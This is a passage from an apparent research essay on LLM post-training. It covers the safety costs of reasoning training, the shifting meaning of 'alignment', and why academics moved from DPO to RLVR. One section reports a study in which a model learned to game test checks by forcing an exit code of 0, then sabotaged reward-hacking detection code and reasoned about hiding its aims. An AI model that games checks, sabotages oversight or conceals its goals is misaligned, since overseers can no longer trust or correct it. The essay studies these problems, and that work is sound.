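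Early academic measurements were less encouraging. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a Qwen model. They asked it 1,000 harmful questions and used a moderation model to judge the answers. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of refusals, either direct refusals after a short fixed thought or refusals with long reasoning from the SafeChain dataset. Their reasoning score is the average of the scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

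| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.8 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| s1.1-32B after direct refusals | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.8 | 56.3 |

Reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. Training on direct refusals almost eliminated them but left the model worse at reasoning than the original. SafeChain weakened reasoning less but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

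These results do not show that RLVR makes models unsafe, because s1.1-32B learned to reason by imitating worked examples, and the safety training was also imitation. Some of the harm was also mild. For example, Huang and colleagues count a correct answer to the question of what "the f word" is in Spanish as a violation. The trade-off also varied by model. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model by only one point. It lowered the score of another model, LIMO, by eight points without making it safer (29.5% harmful answers before, 30.5% after).

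Safety training weakened other abilities even before reasoning models existed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Researchers have since tried to reduce such losses in reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts, such as using shorter reasoning in the safety examples or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) uses RLVR. After fine-tuning the model on safety reasoning, it selects prompts of moderate difficulty and trains the model on them with several verifiable rewards.

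Reasoning models can be safer than other models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compared 32 models and found that the three that best resisted attacks were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series. The researchers credit reasoning and self-reflection for this result, but the models came from companies with different safety training, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. They also found that post-training and distillation can make models less safe.

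Olmo 3 allows a closer comparison, because its developers built a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model from the same 7-billion-parameter base. On their safety tests, where higher is better, the results after each stage were:

| Model | Instruction tuning | DPO | Final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Chat model | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

The reasoning model was much less safe, but the gap was widest after instruction tuning, at 23.7 points, and narrowed to 16.9 points by the end of reinforcement learning, even though the reinforcement learning data had no separate safety category. This suggests that the worked examples were the main problem, at least for this model.

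### Where preference training was dropped

RLVR replaced preference training in models built mainly for mathematics and programming. SimpleRL-Zoo, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO had no preference stage, and Ettinger and colleagues' remark about other reasoning models suggests that this was common. The published recipes for R1 and Olmo 3 suggest that general assistants still used preference training.

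Some researchers worked on both preference optimization and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Hamish Ivison, who led Tülu 2, and Nathan Lambert, who led Tülu 3, were both core contributors to Olmo 3. Counting papers by keyword could suggest that such researchers had left preference optimization when they had only added another training stage. Preference optimization's share of papers probably fell more because of which stage researchers chose to write about than because developers stopped using it, but developers disclose too few full training recipes to measure this.

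## 2024 to 2026: what researchers came to call alignment

While preference optimization dominated academic work on post-training, researchers could call nearly all of that work "alignment". The term fit less well once many of them were training models on math problems with a verifier. Some replaced it, some used it only for the preference stage, and others broadened its meaning. Meanwhile, a small number of safety researchers began testing whether models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning were aligned in the broad sense of pursuing what people intend.

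### "Post-training" becomes the general name

When R1 was released in January 2025, "alignment" could still mean almost any change to a pretrained model. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), written at IBM Research, describes it as the current name for all the steps between pretraining and the filters that screen a model's output. The paper's list of methods includes supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even prompt engineering, which leaves the model unchanged.

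Survey titles were starting to change from "alignment" to "post-training." In 2023, Shen and colleagues had called their survey *Large Language Model Alignment*. In February 2025, Kumar and colleagues published *LLM Post-Training*, with a subtitle about reasoning models. A month later, Tie and colleagues published *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models*, which treats alignment and reasoning as two of five branches of post-training. The term was in use before R1, and the Tülu 3 team had presented their work as a post-training recipe in November 2024. But it became more useful once a large part of the field worked without human preferences, because it didn't imply them.

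The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), founded in 2024, changed the first topic in its *Call for Papers* from "All about alignment" in 2025 to "All about training" in 2026. The 2025 call, which had a late-March deadline, listed fine-tuning, instruction tuning, prompt tuning and reinforcement learning "(with human feedback)" under alignment. One committee's wording is weak evidence about a whole field, but its members do decide how to sort research on language models.

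Renaming the category made it more accurate, because the 2025 heading had never matched the broad sense of alignment well. The organizers listed safety separately, as security, privacy, misinformation and adversarial attacks. They included tuning prompts under alignment but put scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, under evaluation, although it is one of the central problems of alignment in the broad sense.

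Textbooks still use "alignment" as the name for one part of post-training. The October 2026 edition of *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) has an alignment chapter on instruction tuning, RLHF and DPO. A separate chapter on training models to reason covers process supervision and the scaling of training for reasoning. The alignment chapter also has a section on weak-to-strong generalization, a problem that OpenAI researchers posed in 2023. They asked whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor, as an analogy for people supervising superhuman AI. Xiao and Zhu place this problem among the methods of instruction tuning, next to advice on fine-tuning with less data.

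### Is a better mathematician better aligned?

Other writers used "alignment" more broadly. Varshney and colleagues argue that most alignment research aims at the same generic values of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, whatever the setting. They propose specifying alignment along three dimensions: what competence the model should gain, whether it applies everywhere or only in some context, and for whom. Competence includes behaviour, knowledge, and skills such as summarizing emails and turning texts into hip-hop raps.

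Their case for this rests on a hypothetical counselling assistant used in both the United States and China. To be useful in each country, it would need to know different regulations, use different therapeutic skills and follow different norms about involving the family. A developer adapting it to one country would have to work on all of these together, so treating only the norms as alignment might seem artificial.

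If every useful skill counts as alignment, then a model that makes arithmetic errors is misaligned, and training it with a verifier is alignment work. The term then no longer distinguishes a system that tries to do what people want and fails from one that isn't trying, which is the distinction Christiano's 2018 definition was meant to draw. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge how broad the term has become, citing a 2023 description of it as an "empty signifier" and Zachary Lipton's joke that the definition now covers the entire history of technology.

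They do not discuss RLVR, and they were writing as R1 came out, so they cannot have broadened the term "alignment" in response to its success. Their argument only allows RLVR to count as alignment.

Other authors placed GRPO, RLVR's main algorithm, under the alignment label more directly. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* calls it an RLHF method. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) groups the paper that introduced GRPO with the papers that introduced deep reinforcement learning from human preferences and DPO, as work on how algorithms use human feedback.

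Chalkidis, at the University of Copenhagen, is inconsistent about what counts as alignment. In one footnote, he describes the French company Mistral as limiting the scope of alignment for its reasoning model Magistral to problems with verifiable solutions, which would make RLVR a narrow kind of alignment. In another, he explains that aligning language models is hard because nobody can write down a well-defined reward, so people have to judge the answers. By that reasoning, a task with a verifier poses no alignment problem. Both positions are defensible, but training a model on AIME problems is alignment research only under the first.

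### An unspecified target

A more systematic study of the word comes from the University of Stuttgart. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They were interested in sociotechnical alignment, meaning work on whether a model's behaviour is socially desirable, and narrowed the archive down in several steps:

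| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Published from 2022 to 5 August 2025 | 37,260 |
| With an abstract in English | 34,135 |
| With at least two of seven keywords, such as "alignment", "preferences" and "moral" | 1,089 |
| After removal of clusters on other topics | 790 |
| About alignment, in the annotators' judgment | 497 |
| With a social aspect, and about text only | 281 |

Three master's students in computational linguistics read the 790 titles and abstracts. They first practised on two batches of 50. On whether a paper was about alignment, their average agreement rose from 0.55 in the first batch to 0.80 in the second, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They then noted what each paper was trying to align, in their own words, and could give a paper several labels. If the abstract did not make the target clear, they marked it as underspecified. After the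 researchers merged similar labels, these were the most common:

| Alignment target | Papers | Share of the 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 69 | 25% |
| Safety | 62 | 22% |
| Culture | 33 | 12% |
| Social and demographic factors | 32 | 11% |
| Personalization | 31 | 11% |
| Morals and ethics | 26 | 9% |
| Factuality and faithfulness | 22 | 8% |
| Bias and fairness | 19 | 7% |

The largest group of papers on socially desirable behaviour did not make clear in the abstract which behaviour they meant. The annotators labelled targets from titles and abstracts alone, so some of these papers may explain it in the main text. Dönmez and Falenska report how well the annotators agreed on whether a paper was about alignment and had a social aspect, but not how well they agreed on its target.

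Dönmez and Falenska also sorted the abstracts by their vocabulary and read a selection of the papers closely. The largest resulting group, 75 papers, treats alignment as collecting preferences and optimizing for them. They object that a preference is only indirect evidence of what lies behind it. They distinguish values, which are abstract priorities such as equality; norms, which are expectations in a given setting, such as disclosing one's sources; and moral judgments, such as that lying is wrong. A rater who prefers one answer to another might be responding to any of these, or just to the writing. Dönmez and Falenska recommend that authors who have only measured general preferences not claim to have aligned a model with human values unless they can justify the step.

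None of the 25 original labels covers whether a model hides its aims or whether people can supervise a system more capable than they are. "Safety" is the closest, but the papers grouped under it by vocabulary are mostly about jailbreaks, red-teaming and defences against harmful requests. Alignment in this literature therefore usually means producing suitable answers.

The corpus is less useful for judging how RLVR affected the use of the word "alignment". Dönmez and Falenska removed clusters they judged mostly unrelated to alignment, including one on reasoning and self-improvement, with 38 papers, and one on code generation, with 14. If some researchers were calling RLVR alignment, their papers may have been in those clusters. The counts also pool more than three years of research, and given how long papers take to appear, researchers must have finished the work for most of them before RLVR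 spread. The vagueness that the counts show therefore largely predates RLVR.

### How companies used the word

Chalkidis studied companies rather than academics. He searched the public documents for six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) for answers to ten questions. These included what the developers wanted the model to align with, who had chosen those objectives, which took priority when they conflicted, and how the company had recruited and trained its annotators.

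All six families use helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness as their basic objectives, a scheme that Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021. Developers have since broadened their definition of harm to include help with weapons and cyberattacks, and some now try to reduce flattery and deception. Chalkidis found no developer that had replaced the scheme. The documents for half of the families did not identify who had chosen the objectives.

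The Qwen reports show most clearly how the meaning of "alignment" narrowed as reasoning became more important. In 2024, Alibaba wrote that post-training brought Qwen2's output into "harmony with human values". For Qwen2.5, it listed six criteria for labelling data, including conciseness and relevance. By May 2025, when Qwen3 came out, Alibaba was also training its models to reason, and it used "preference alignment" to improve "helpfulness, engagement, and style" and give users a more satisfying experience.

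The documents also became less informative. OpenAI reported the number, nationality, age and education of the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, and Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Chalkidis found no comparable details for their later models. Anthropic had published an early preference dataset, and OpenAI had published comparisons from two projects that preceded InstructGPT, but neither had released the data behind its later models. Companies choose what to disclose, so the narrowing in the Qwen reports could partly be a change in how Alibaba describes its work. Chalkidis also left out DeepSeek, Kimi and OLMo, the developers whose RLVR reports academics relied on most.

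### Conferences and funders adopt the label

The word "alignment" entered official categories as it became less common in the names of methods. ICLR's calls for papers for 2024 and 2027 both invited work on "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", but its 2026 submission form had a subject area called "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". The 1,512 submissions mentioned earlier were in this area. They include an attack on image-compression software and a method for condensing data held by several parties, so the total is a poor measure of how many people work on alignment in either sense.

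AAAI, a long-established general AI conference, had a separate track for AI alignment at its 2026 meeting. Governments also began funding research under that name. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that is open to university researchers. It supports work on alignment in the broad sense of making sure that advanced systems act as intended.

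A recognized research category attracts people from neighbouring subjects. In 2026, ICLR hosted a workshop called Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems. Its organizers argue that existing ideas of fairness, developed mainly for predictive systems, are no longer enough, and that the field should now examine how developers align models. This is a sensible extension of fairness research, and it means that more work on fairness will be called "alignment".

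Some uses of the word are unrelated. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a brain and a neural network, represent the same things in similar ways. The organizers of an ICLR workshop on the subject counted 688 papers on it among the 2026 submissions, up from 443. A title search for "alignment" would include many of these. Even in Dönmez and Falenska's much more careful procedure, annotators rejected 293 of the 790 papers that had passed the automatic filters.

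### Reward hacking as a test of motives

Alignment in the broad sense concerns what a system is trying to do, and for years researchers had few ways to study this in a real language model. Reinforcement learning with a verifier gave them one. A programming task has a stated purpose and an automatic test, so when a model passes the test while ignoring the purpose, researchers can see which one it pursued. They can then check whether a model that learns to cheat this way also changes in other respects.

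In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic continued training a pretrained model on data that included invented documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training runs, choosing tasks with known loopholes. One trick was to make the program quit with an exit code of 0, which the testing software counted as passing every test.

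The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. At the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of quite different behaviour. Nobody had trained it to sabotage code or hide its aims, but when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

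The researchers tried to repair the model with RLHF on ordinary chat prompts. It then behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps using tools. A rater comparing its chat answers would have found nothing wrong, so the training had worked by the narrow standard. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in this setting helped more. It still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The researchers think that a model that has learned to regard cheating as wrong comes to act like the kind of system that does wrong things, and that permission to cheat breaks the link between cheating and other misbehaviour.

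This experiment shows that the effect can happen but doesn't measure how often it does, because MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model about the loopholes and selected tasks that had them. It matters for the meaning of alignment because the harm began with an imperfect verifier, which academic papers on RLVR had mostly treated as a source of noisy rewards or inflated scores.

A second difficulty is that a model can care about its reward without cheating. In most training, the same answer satisfies both the grader and the user, so good behaviour does not show which one the model is trying to satisfy. A researcher could separate the two motives by teaching a model that its grader and its users want different things, then observing which it does. Repeating the test on versions of the model from different stages of training would show whether reinforcement learning makes it more likely to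 side with the grader.

Training on more varied tasks could encourage reward-seeking because, for a fixed amount of compute, variety favours strategies that work across all the tasks, and seeking reward is one of them.

Suppose a developer rewards 1,000 successful answers, spread evenly across different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn about 100 rewards if there are 10 kinds, but only about 10 if there are 100. A habit of working out what the grader checks and supplying it can earn rewards on every kind. Adding more kinds of task therefore reduces the reinforcement for narrow tricks but not for this general habit.

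Seeking reward and doing what the user intended are both general strategies, so training on varied tasks does not by itself favor either one. Tasks where the grader is wrong favor reward-seeking, because only a model that follows the grader earns the reward there. If that is right, developers who add subjects to RLVR to make reasoning generalize may also be helping reward-seeking generalize, unless their verifiers are very good.

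University researchers could not have repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic exactly, because outsiders cannot obtain the tasks on which the company trains Claude. But they could test for reward-seeking in open models. The Allen Institute released the intermediate models from each stage of Tülu 3, and a university group could give those models conflicting beliefs about graders and users. Many academics were already studying how RLVR changes a model, but they mostly asked whether it made the model more capable, as in the pass@k and random-reward studies.

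### Dropped, diluted, transferred or divided?

Researchers stopped using "alignment" as a general name for training methods, as COLM's new heading and the post-training surveys suggest. But the term is gaining conference tracks and public money, and a textbook revised in October 2026 still uses it for preference training.

"Diluted" accurately describes the term "alignment". A quarter of the Stuttgart papers did not specify a target, and an ICLR category whose name begins with "alignment" includes work on image compression. Dilution is a less convincing account of what changed after R1, because critics were already calling the term empty in 2023 and most of the Stuttgart papers come from research done before RLVR became popular.

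The label "alignment" could have carried over to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards only if researchers who moved to verifiers kept using it. Surveys that classify GRPO under human feedback show some signs of this, and *Scopes of Alignment* provides an argument for it. The best-known academic projects provide little evidence of it. SimpleRL-Zoo, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO are all named after reinforcement learning or reasoning, and their developers judged them by mathematics scores.

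The use of the term "alignment" appears to have split. Researchers still used it in the narrow sense for preference training, though increasingly as one stage among several and, at Alibaba, as a matter of style. They mostly called training with verifiers "reasoning" or "post-training". Safety researchers and funders such as the UK institute kept the broad sense, and reinforcement learning gave safety researchers a new way to study alignment in that sense. This conclusion rests on a modest number of documents. It is least certain about whether the label carried over to RLVR, because the one large study of how papers use the word excluded the cluster on reasoning. A count of how often the abstracts of RLVR papers describe the work as alignment could still overturn the conclusion.

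## Competing explanations of the move, tested against its timing and content

The move from preferences to verifiers invites an argument about why university researchers had worked on preferences in the first place:

1. They took up preference training when the leading AI companies did.
2. They left it when the companies' frontier moved to reasoning.
3. People who cared mainly about alignment would have stayed.
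4. So the earlier surge followed industry, not concern about alignment.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, though some have defended parts of it. In an MIT Sloan article, Nur Ahmed warns that industry benchmarks increasingly shape the research agenda, and that postdoctoral work will tend to follow industry's lead if those benchmarks prevail. This is close to the first premise, but Ahmed is writing about AI in general. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites studies that found AI research narrowing to a limited number of tasks and methods, especially in work by companies or mixed teams.

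There is also evidence against the second premise. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe how a university project on preference data, begun in early 2025, ended up in Olmo 3. Their example shows that not everyone left preference research, though they don't discuss anyone's motives.

### What each explanation predicts

Following industry is one of at least five explanations, and they differ in what they predict:

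| Explanation | When work on verifiers rises | What researchers work on | What preference researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following industry | When leading companies change method, so from September 2024 | The companies' problems and benchmarks | Switch |
| Concern about alignment | No rush after o1 or R1 | Safety of the new models, oversight, reward hacking | Stay, or move to other safety problems |
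| A cheap, open recipe | When outsiders can get a recipe that works | Whatever the released models and code make easy | Switch if they can afford to |
| Exhaustion of the old problem | After preference work slows, whatever companies do | Any fresh problem | Leave in several directions |
| New entrants | As newcomers arrive | Whatever is current when they start | Stay |

More than one of these can be true. A newcomer can follow industry, and an open recipe can come from a company.

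### Why preferences took off in 2023

Christiano and colleagues published their RLHF paper in 2017 and gave safety as one of their reasons for the work. University researchers could have taken up RLHF for that reason in the five years before ChatGPT, but few did.

Interest grew quickly afterwards. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) sorted 16,979 preprints from January 2018 to September 2023 into 40 topics. "Human Feedback & Interaction" was one of the three topics whose share grew fastest in 2023. The category is broad and includes research on how people use language models, but the timing of its growth fits the first premise.

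The timing doesn't rule out concern about alignment as a motive, because ChatGPT may have increased that concern too. In the same data, the share of papers on the societal implications of language models quadrupled in 2023. A researcher who started to worry about AI when ChatGPT came out would have begun work at the same time as one who wanted to join a popular field.

University researchers also didn't copy the companies' method. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that closed models in 2024 went through many stages of RLHF, while open recipes went from instruction tuning to DPO and then RLVR. The explanation based on industry accounts for why academics took up the companies' problem, but the one based on cheap recipes is needed to explain why they mostly worked on it with DPO, a Stanford method that suited their budgets.

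### GRPO, o1 and R1 as a test of timing

Four publications in less than a year gave outsiders different combinations of a striking result and a usable method:

| Date | Publication | Result | What outsiders could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH | The GRPO algorithm |
| September 2024 | o1 | 74% on AIME 2024, against 12% for GPT-4o | Almost nothing |
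| November 2024 | Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters) | 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH | Data, code and models |
| January 2025 | R1-Zero | 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024 | Weights and a description of the method |

GRPO's release alone didn't cause a rapid shift in research. Several months later, RLHF was still a keyword on about a quarter of popular reinforcement learning papers. GRPO's share had risen to 65% by early 2025.

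The announcement of o1 is a better test of whether academics follow industry, because OpenAI showed the direction of frontier research without explaining its methods. Papers for ICML 2025 were due four and a half months later, but reinforcement learning's share of accepted papers was hardly higher than its share of ICLR submissions the previous autumn. Its share at ICLR rose clearly only in autumn 2025, well after R1.

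This comparison is rough because the keyword isn't specific to language models. Four and a half months is also a short time to work out an undisclosed method and write a paper about it. At least one university group had already begun the move, since the HKUST researchers had run many of their experiments before R1 came out.

DPO had spread in a similar way. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that people took until about autumn 2023 to find the right data and settings, and that Zephyr, Tülu 2 and other models then "opened the floodgates" of post-training research. A convincing public demonstration came about five months after DPO was introduced and about eleven months after GRPO was. Most of the papers on each algorithm came after its demonstration.

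That is good evidence that researchers were waiting for something they could use. It is weaker evidence that they weren't following industry, because R1 was a company's model and matched o1. Tülu 3 could have distinguished between the two explanations, because it was a complete recipe released by a non-profit institute without a frontier result. But R1 arrived two months later, before anyone could see whether Tülu 3 would prompt much follow-up work. Tülu 3's small gains make it doubtful that it would have.

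Some of the delay may have been technical. *Lecture 5* of Lambert's RLHF Book course attributes the fact that reinforcement learning now works to stable tools, clean rewards in mathematics and code, and base models that were good enough only from about 2024. Alibaba released Qwen2.5, the base for most university replications, a week after OpenAI announced o1. A researcher who ignored OpenAI but needed a capable open model would therefore have started at about the same time as one who followed it.

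Better software also helps explain why replications appeared within days of R1. In Interconnects' *An unexpected RL Renaissance*, a talk given during the rush, Lambert says the infrastructure was far better than during the first wave of RLHF. He also describes "complete faith" that the new training methods would work, and thinks this faith was justified. Researchers with that confidence did not need a company's money or a new view of alignment to change subject.

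### Had preference research run out of problems?

Shortly before DPO appeared, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 26 people in natural language processing about how their field changes. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that many described the same cycle. After an important paper, others apply the new method to one task after another, which interviewees called "picking the low-hanging fruit" or following the bandwagon. When the obvious extensions run out, researchers turn to the method's flaws, and eventually somebody finds a new method.

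Research on DPO went through the first part of this cycle quickly. Geng and Lambert label the variants of 2023 and 2024 an "algorithm zoo", and by late 2024 Razin and colleagues were studying likelihood displacement. But if exhaustion had started the move, preference research should have slowed before R1, and it was still growing in the conference data. The best evidence that new loss functions had stopped helping also appeared only in February 2025, after R1. Exhaustion probably made it easier for researchers to leave preference optimization, but it is unlikely to have started the move.

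Researchers also still had plenty to study in preference optimization, though much of it required running a whole training pipeline. The Delta Learning work kept the DPO loss but changed the data, and got a large improvement from cheap, weak models. Geng and Lambert point out that papers usually study preference training by itself, while developers have to make it work with the other training stages. In their experience, the better instruction-tuned model could end up much worse after DPO.

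The speed of the move is little evidence about alignment in particular, because AI researchers often change subject quickly. Du and colleagues found that a topic typically took eight months to reach its largest share of popular papers and then lost half of that share in one month. The one-month figure exaggerates the speed of decline, because many of the topics were small and a topic's best month is partly luck, so we should expect a sharp drop afterwards. Instruction tuning, by contrast, took seven months to lose half its peak share.

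Conference topics can rise just as abruptly. Khanbayov and Kurban counted about 128 papers in 2022 on diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images, and 2,101 in 2025. Rapid changes of subject are normal in AI, so the move away from preference optimization needs no special explanation. If concern about alignment was keeping many researchers in that field, its effect is hard to see in these figures.

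### What researchers chose to work on

The content of the new work reveals more about alignment than its timing does. Most of the best-known projects tried to raise scores in competition mathematics. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, for example, compared their results with DeepSeek's. University groups could instead have used the R1 method to study whether reasoning models hide their aims or cheat on tests.

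One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees had described how such comparisons become compulsory. Everyone used to know that Google's system was better because Google had more data, the interviewee said, and reviewers did not expect academics to match it, but now they did. Ahmed worries about this mechanism, which can affect even researchers who have never taken a company's money.

Researchers seeking convenience would have made many of the same choices. Competition problems come with answers that a short program can check, and small Qwen models visibly improve at solving them. Another interviewee said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Gururaja and colleagues call this a software lottery, in which a method succeeds partly because good tools for it happen to exist. The choice of AIME and Qwen therefore cannot show whether researchers were following industry or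 saving time.

Not everyone worked on mathematics. Among the 1,268 reinforcement learning papers in Du and colleagues' collection, 123 were also labelled "mathematical reasoning", while 152 concerned models that combine vision and language. The first number is surely too low, since each paper had only two or three topic labels. Still, the spread into images looks like the bandwagon phase the interviewees described, in which people try a successful method on everything.

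Concern about alignment better explains a minority of the work. The Georgia Tech group measured how reasoning training affected safety, and others tried to reduce the damage. However, in the tally of ICLR 2026 posters, about four times as many were on reasoning as on safety.

The explanation that academics followed industry does not account well for the studies of pass@k and random rewards, which questioned the companies' method instead of extending it. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees generally found work on a method's flaws more interesting than the first round of applications, and thought it came later. With RLVR, such work began within three months of R1's release, while other groups were still replicating the model.

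### Industry's money and industry's topics

Several studies have measured how closely academic AI research is tied to companies. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, examined 78,187 papers on language processing and the CVs or web pages of 681 people who had published at ACL 2022. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences for company funding. Movva and colleagues recorded where the authors of language-model preprints worked. The results depend heavily on what counts as a tie:

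| Source | Tie to industry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and colleagues | Paper has an author at one of 100 large technology companies | 5% in 2017, 14% in 2022 |
| Movva and colleagues | Preprint has an author at any company with at least ten papers | 32%, 2018 to 2023 |
| Gnewuch and colleagues | Paper acknowledges company funding | 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
| Abdalla and colleagues | Faculty member has had a company grant or award | 66% |
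| Abdalla and colleagues | Student has had a company internship or scholarship | 74% |

The last two figures are much higher because they cover a person's whole career. A student who spent one summer at Google counts, even if none of the student's papers mentions the company. These figures are also less certain because they come from one conference and include only people whose information was online.

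A tie to a company doesn't show that the company influenced anyone's choice of subject. Movva and colleagues come closer to showing this by ranking topics by how over-represented each was among papers from companies, universities and mixed teams. The rankings for mixed teams and companies had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be identical and 0 unrelated. The correlation between mixed teams and universities was −0.87. The negative correlation is partly arithmetic, because university papers make up most of the total, so topics the other two groups favour will look under-represented among university papers. The positive correlation is more informative, because it indicates that academics who write with companies tend to work on companies' topics.

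Researchers who intern at or partner with companies may have wanted to work on those topics anyway. Companies choose interns and partners with suitable interests, so the correlation between company ties and research topics would appear even if nobody changed subject. Movva and colleagues say they can tell from their data how research shifted, but not why.

Companies have more obvious reasons to prefer some research questions to others in social media than in post-training. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in 49% of the published work it examined. These ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which often tests individuals' reactions to false headlines. Companies gave less support to research on the platforms themselves, which is more likely to reveal harm the platforms cause. One would look for a similar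 skew in post-training research, but no comparable study has sorted DPO and RLVR papers by their authors' funding.

Abdalla and colleagues' data suggest a way to test whether industry funding drove the move. They found that 72% of faculty in the United States and 69% in China had received industry funding, compared with 38% in Europe. If funding drove the move, European faculty should have moved later or in smaller numbers. The difference might be hard to detect, because students do much of the research and the funding gap among them is smaller (81% in the United States, 75% in China and 65% in Europe).

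All three datasets on AI end before GRPO existed, so they describe only the conditions for the move. One relevant trend is that the combined share of language-model preprints from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3% before 2023 to 13.0% in 2023. Movva and colleagues suspect that this reflects secrecy or less interest in basic research. Academics can build only on what a company publishes, which may be why DeepSeek's disclosures influenced the field more than OpenAI's better-known model had.

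### What researchers say about their motives

There is little direct evidence about motives. No one appears to have surveyed researchers about why they started or stopped working on preference optimization. The interviews by Gururaja and colleagues are the closest substitute, but they ended in May 2023, the month DPO came out, and covered mostly established researchers at North American institutions.

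The interviewees described strong pressures unrelated to alignment. One said that the immediate goal of a typical paper is to gain another 2% on a benchmark. Some had done predictable follow-up work early in their careers as insurance against riskier projects. Yet many, especially those in early or mid-career, also saw positive social change as a goal of progress in the field. They largely agreed that the incentives reward the easiest work over the most fulfilling, and most were unhappy about it.

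If so, researchers' papers are a poor guide to what they care about. A 2022 survey of 327 language researchers, which Gururaja and colleagues cite, found that many thought AI could lead to a catastrophe this century. Many also feared that private companies had too much influence on the field. Researchers already had these concerns when few academics were working on RLHF.

Lambert offers excitement as a simpler motive. He writes that working on DPO variants in 2024 felt as exciting as reinforcement learning did in 2025 or training models to use tools did in 2026. He doesn't suggest that alignment was what made the DPO work exciting. But this is one person's recollection, and Lambert worked at a well-equipped institute.

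### Does leaving reveal why someone came?

A researcher who began working on preference optimization out of concern in 2023 could have lost interest by 2025. Leaving that work is evidence about the original motive only if one motive makes leaving more likely than the other.

Suppose half of preference researchers were following industry and half were concerned about alignment. If 80% of the followers and 40% of the concerned researchers left, two-thirds of those who left would be followers. If both groups left at the same rate, those who left would still be evenly split, and we could not infer from the move why they had taken up preference research.

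The rates could have been similar. Preference training on chat answers does little to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, and Razin and colleagues had shown that DPO could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Someone worried about advanced AI might reasonably have concluded that another DPO variant was a waste of time. RLVR could even have looked safer. *Lecture 5* lists among RLVR's attractions clean rewards that avoid RLHF's problems with reward hacking, although verifiers turned out to have loopholes too. The third premise, that people who cared about alignment would have stayed, is therefore the weakest part of the argument.

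The work researchers took up is better evidence than the fact that they left. Suppose that both groups left at the same rate, but 90% of the departing followers took up mathematics or coding with no safety tests, compared with 30% of the departing concerned researchers. Three-quarters of the people who made that move would then be followers. These numbers are invented, and getting real ones would require tracing individual authors.

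Newcomers may also account for part of the change, but how much is unsettled. In Movva and colleagues' data, 49.5% of first authors on language-model papers in 2023 had never published on language processing. Of these newcomers, 57% had published in another field, and the rest had no earlier preprint in computer science or statistics. With so many newcomers, GRPO could have overtaken RLHF even if every preference researcher had kept working on preference optimization.

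This explanation warrants caution for two reasons. First, the 2023 newcomers mostly applied language models in their own fields, while experienced authors wrote more about improving and understanding the models, so turnover among post-training researchers may have been lower. Second, newcomers who chose GRPO because it was prominent were following industry too. Their choice would be evidence of how the field recruits people, but not of why an earlier group had worked on DPO.

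### DeepSeek and the Allen Institute

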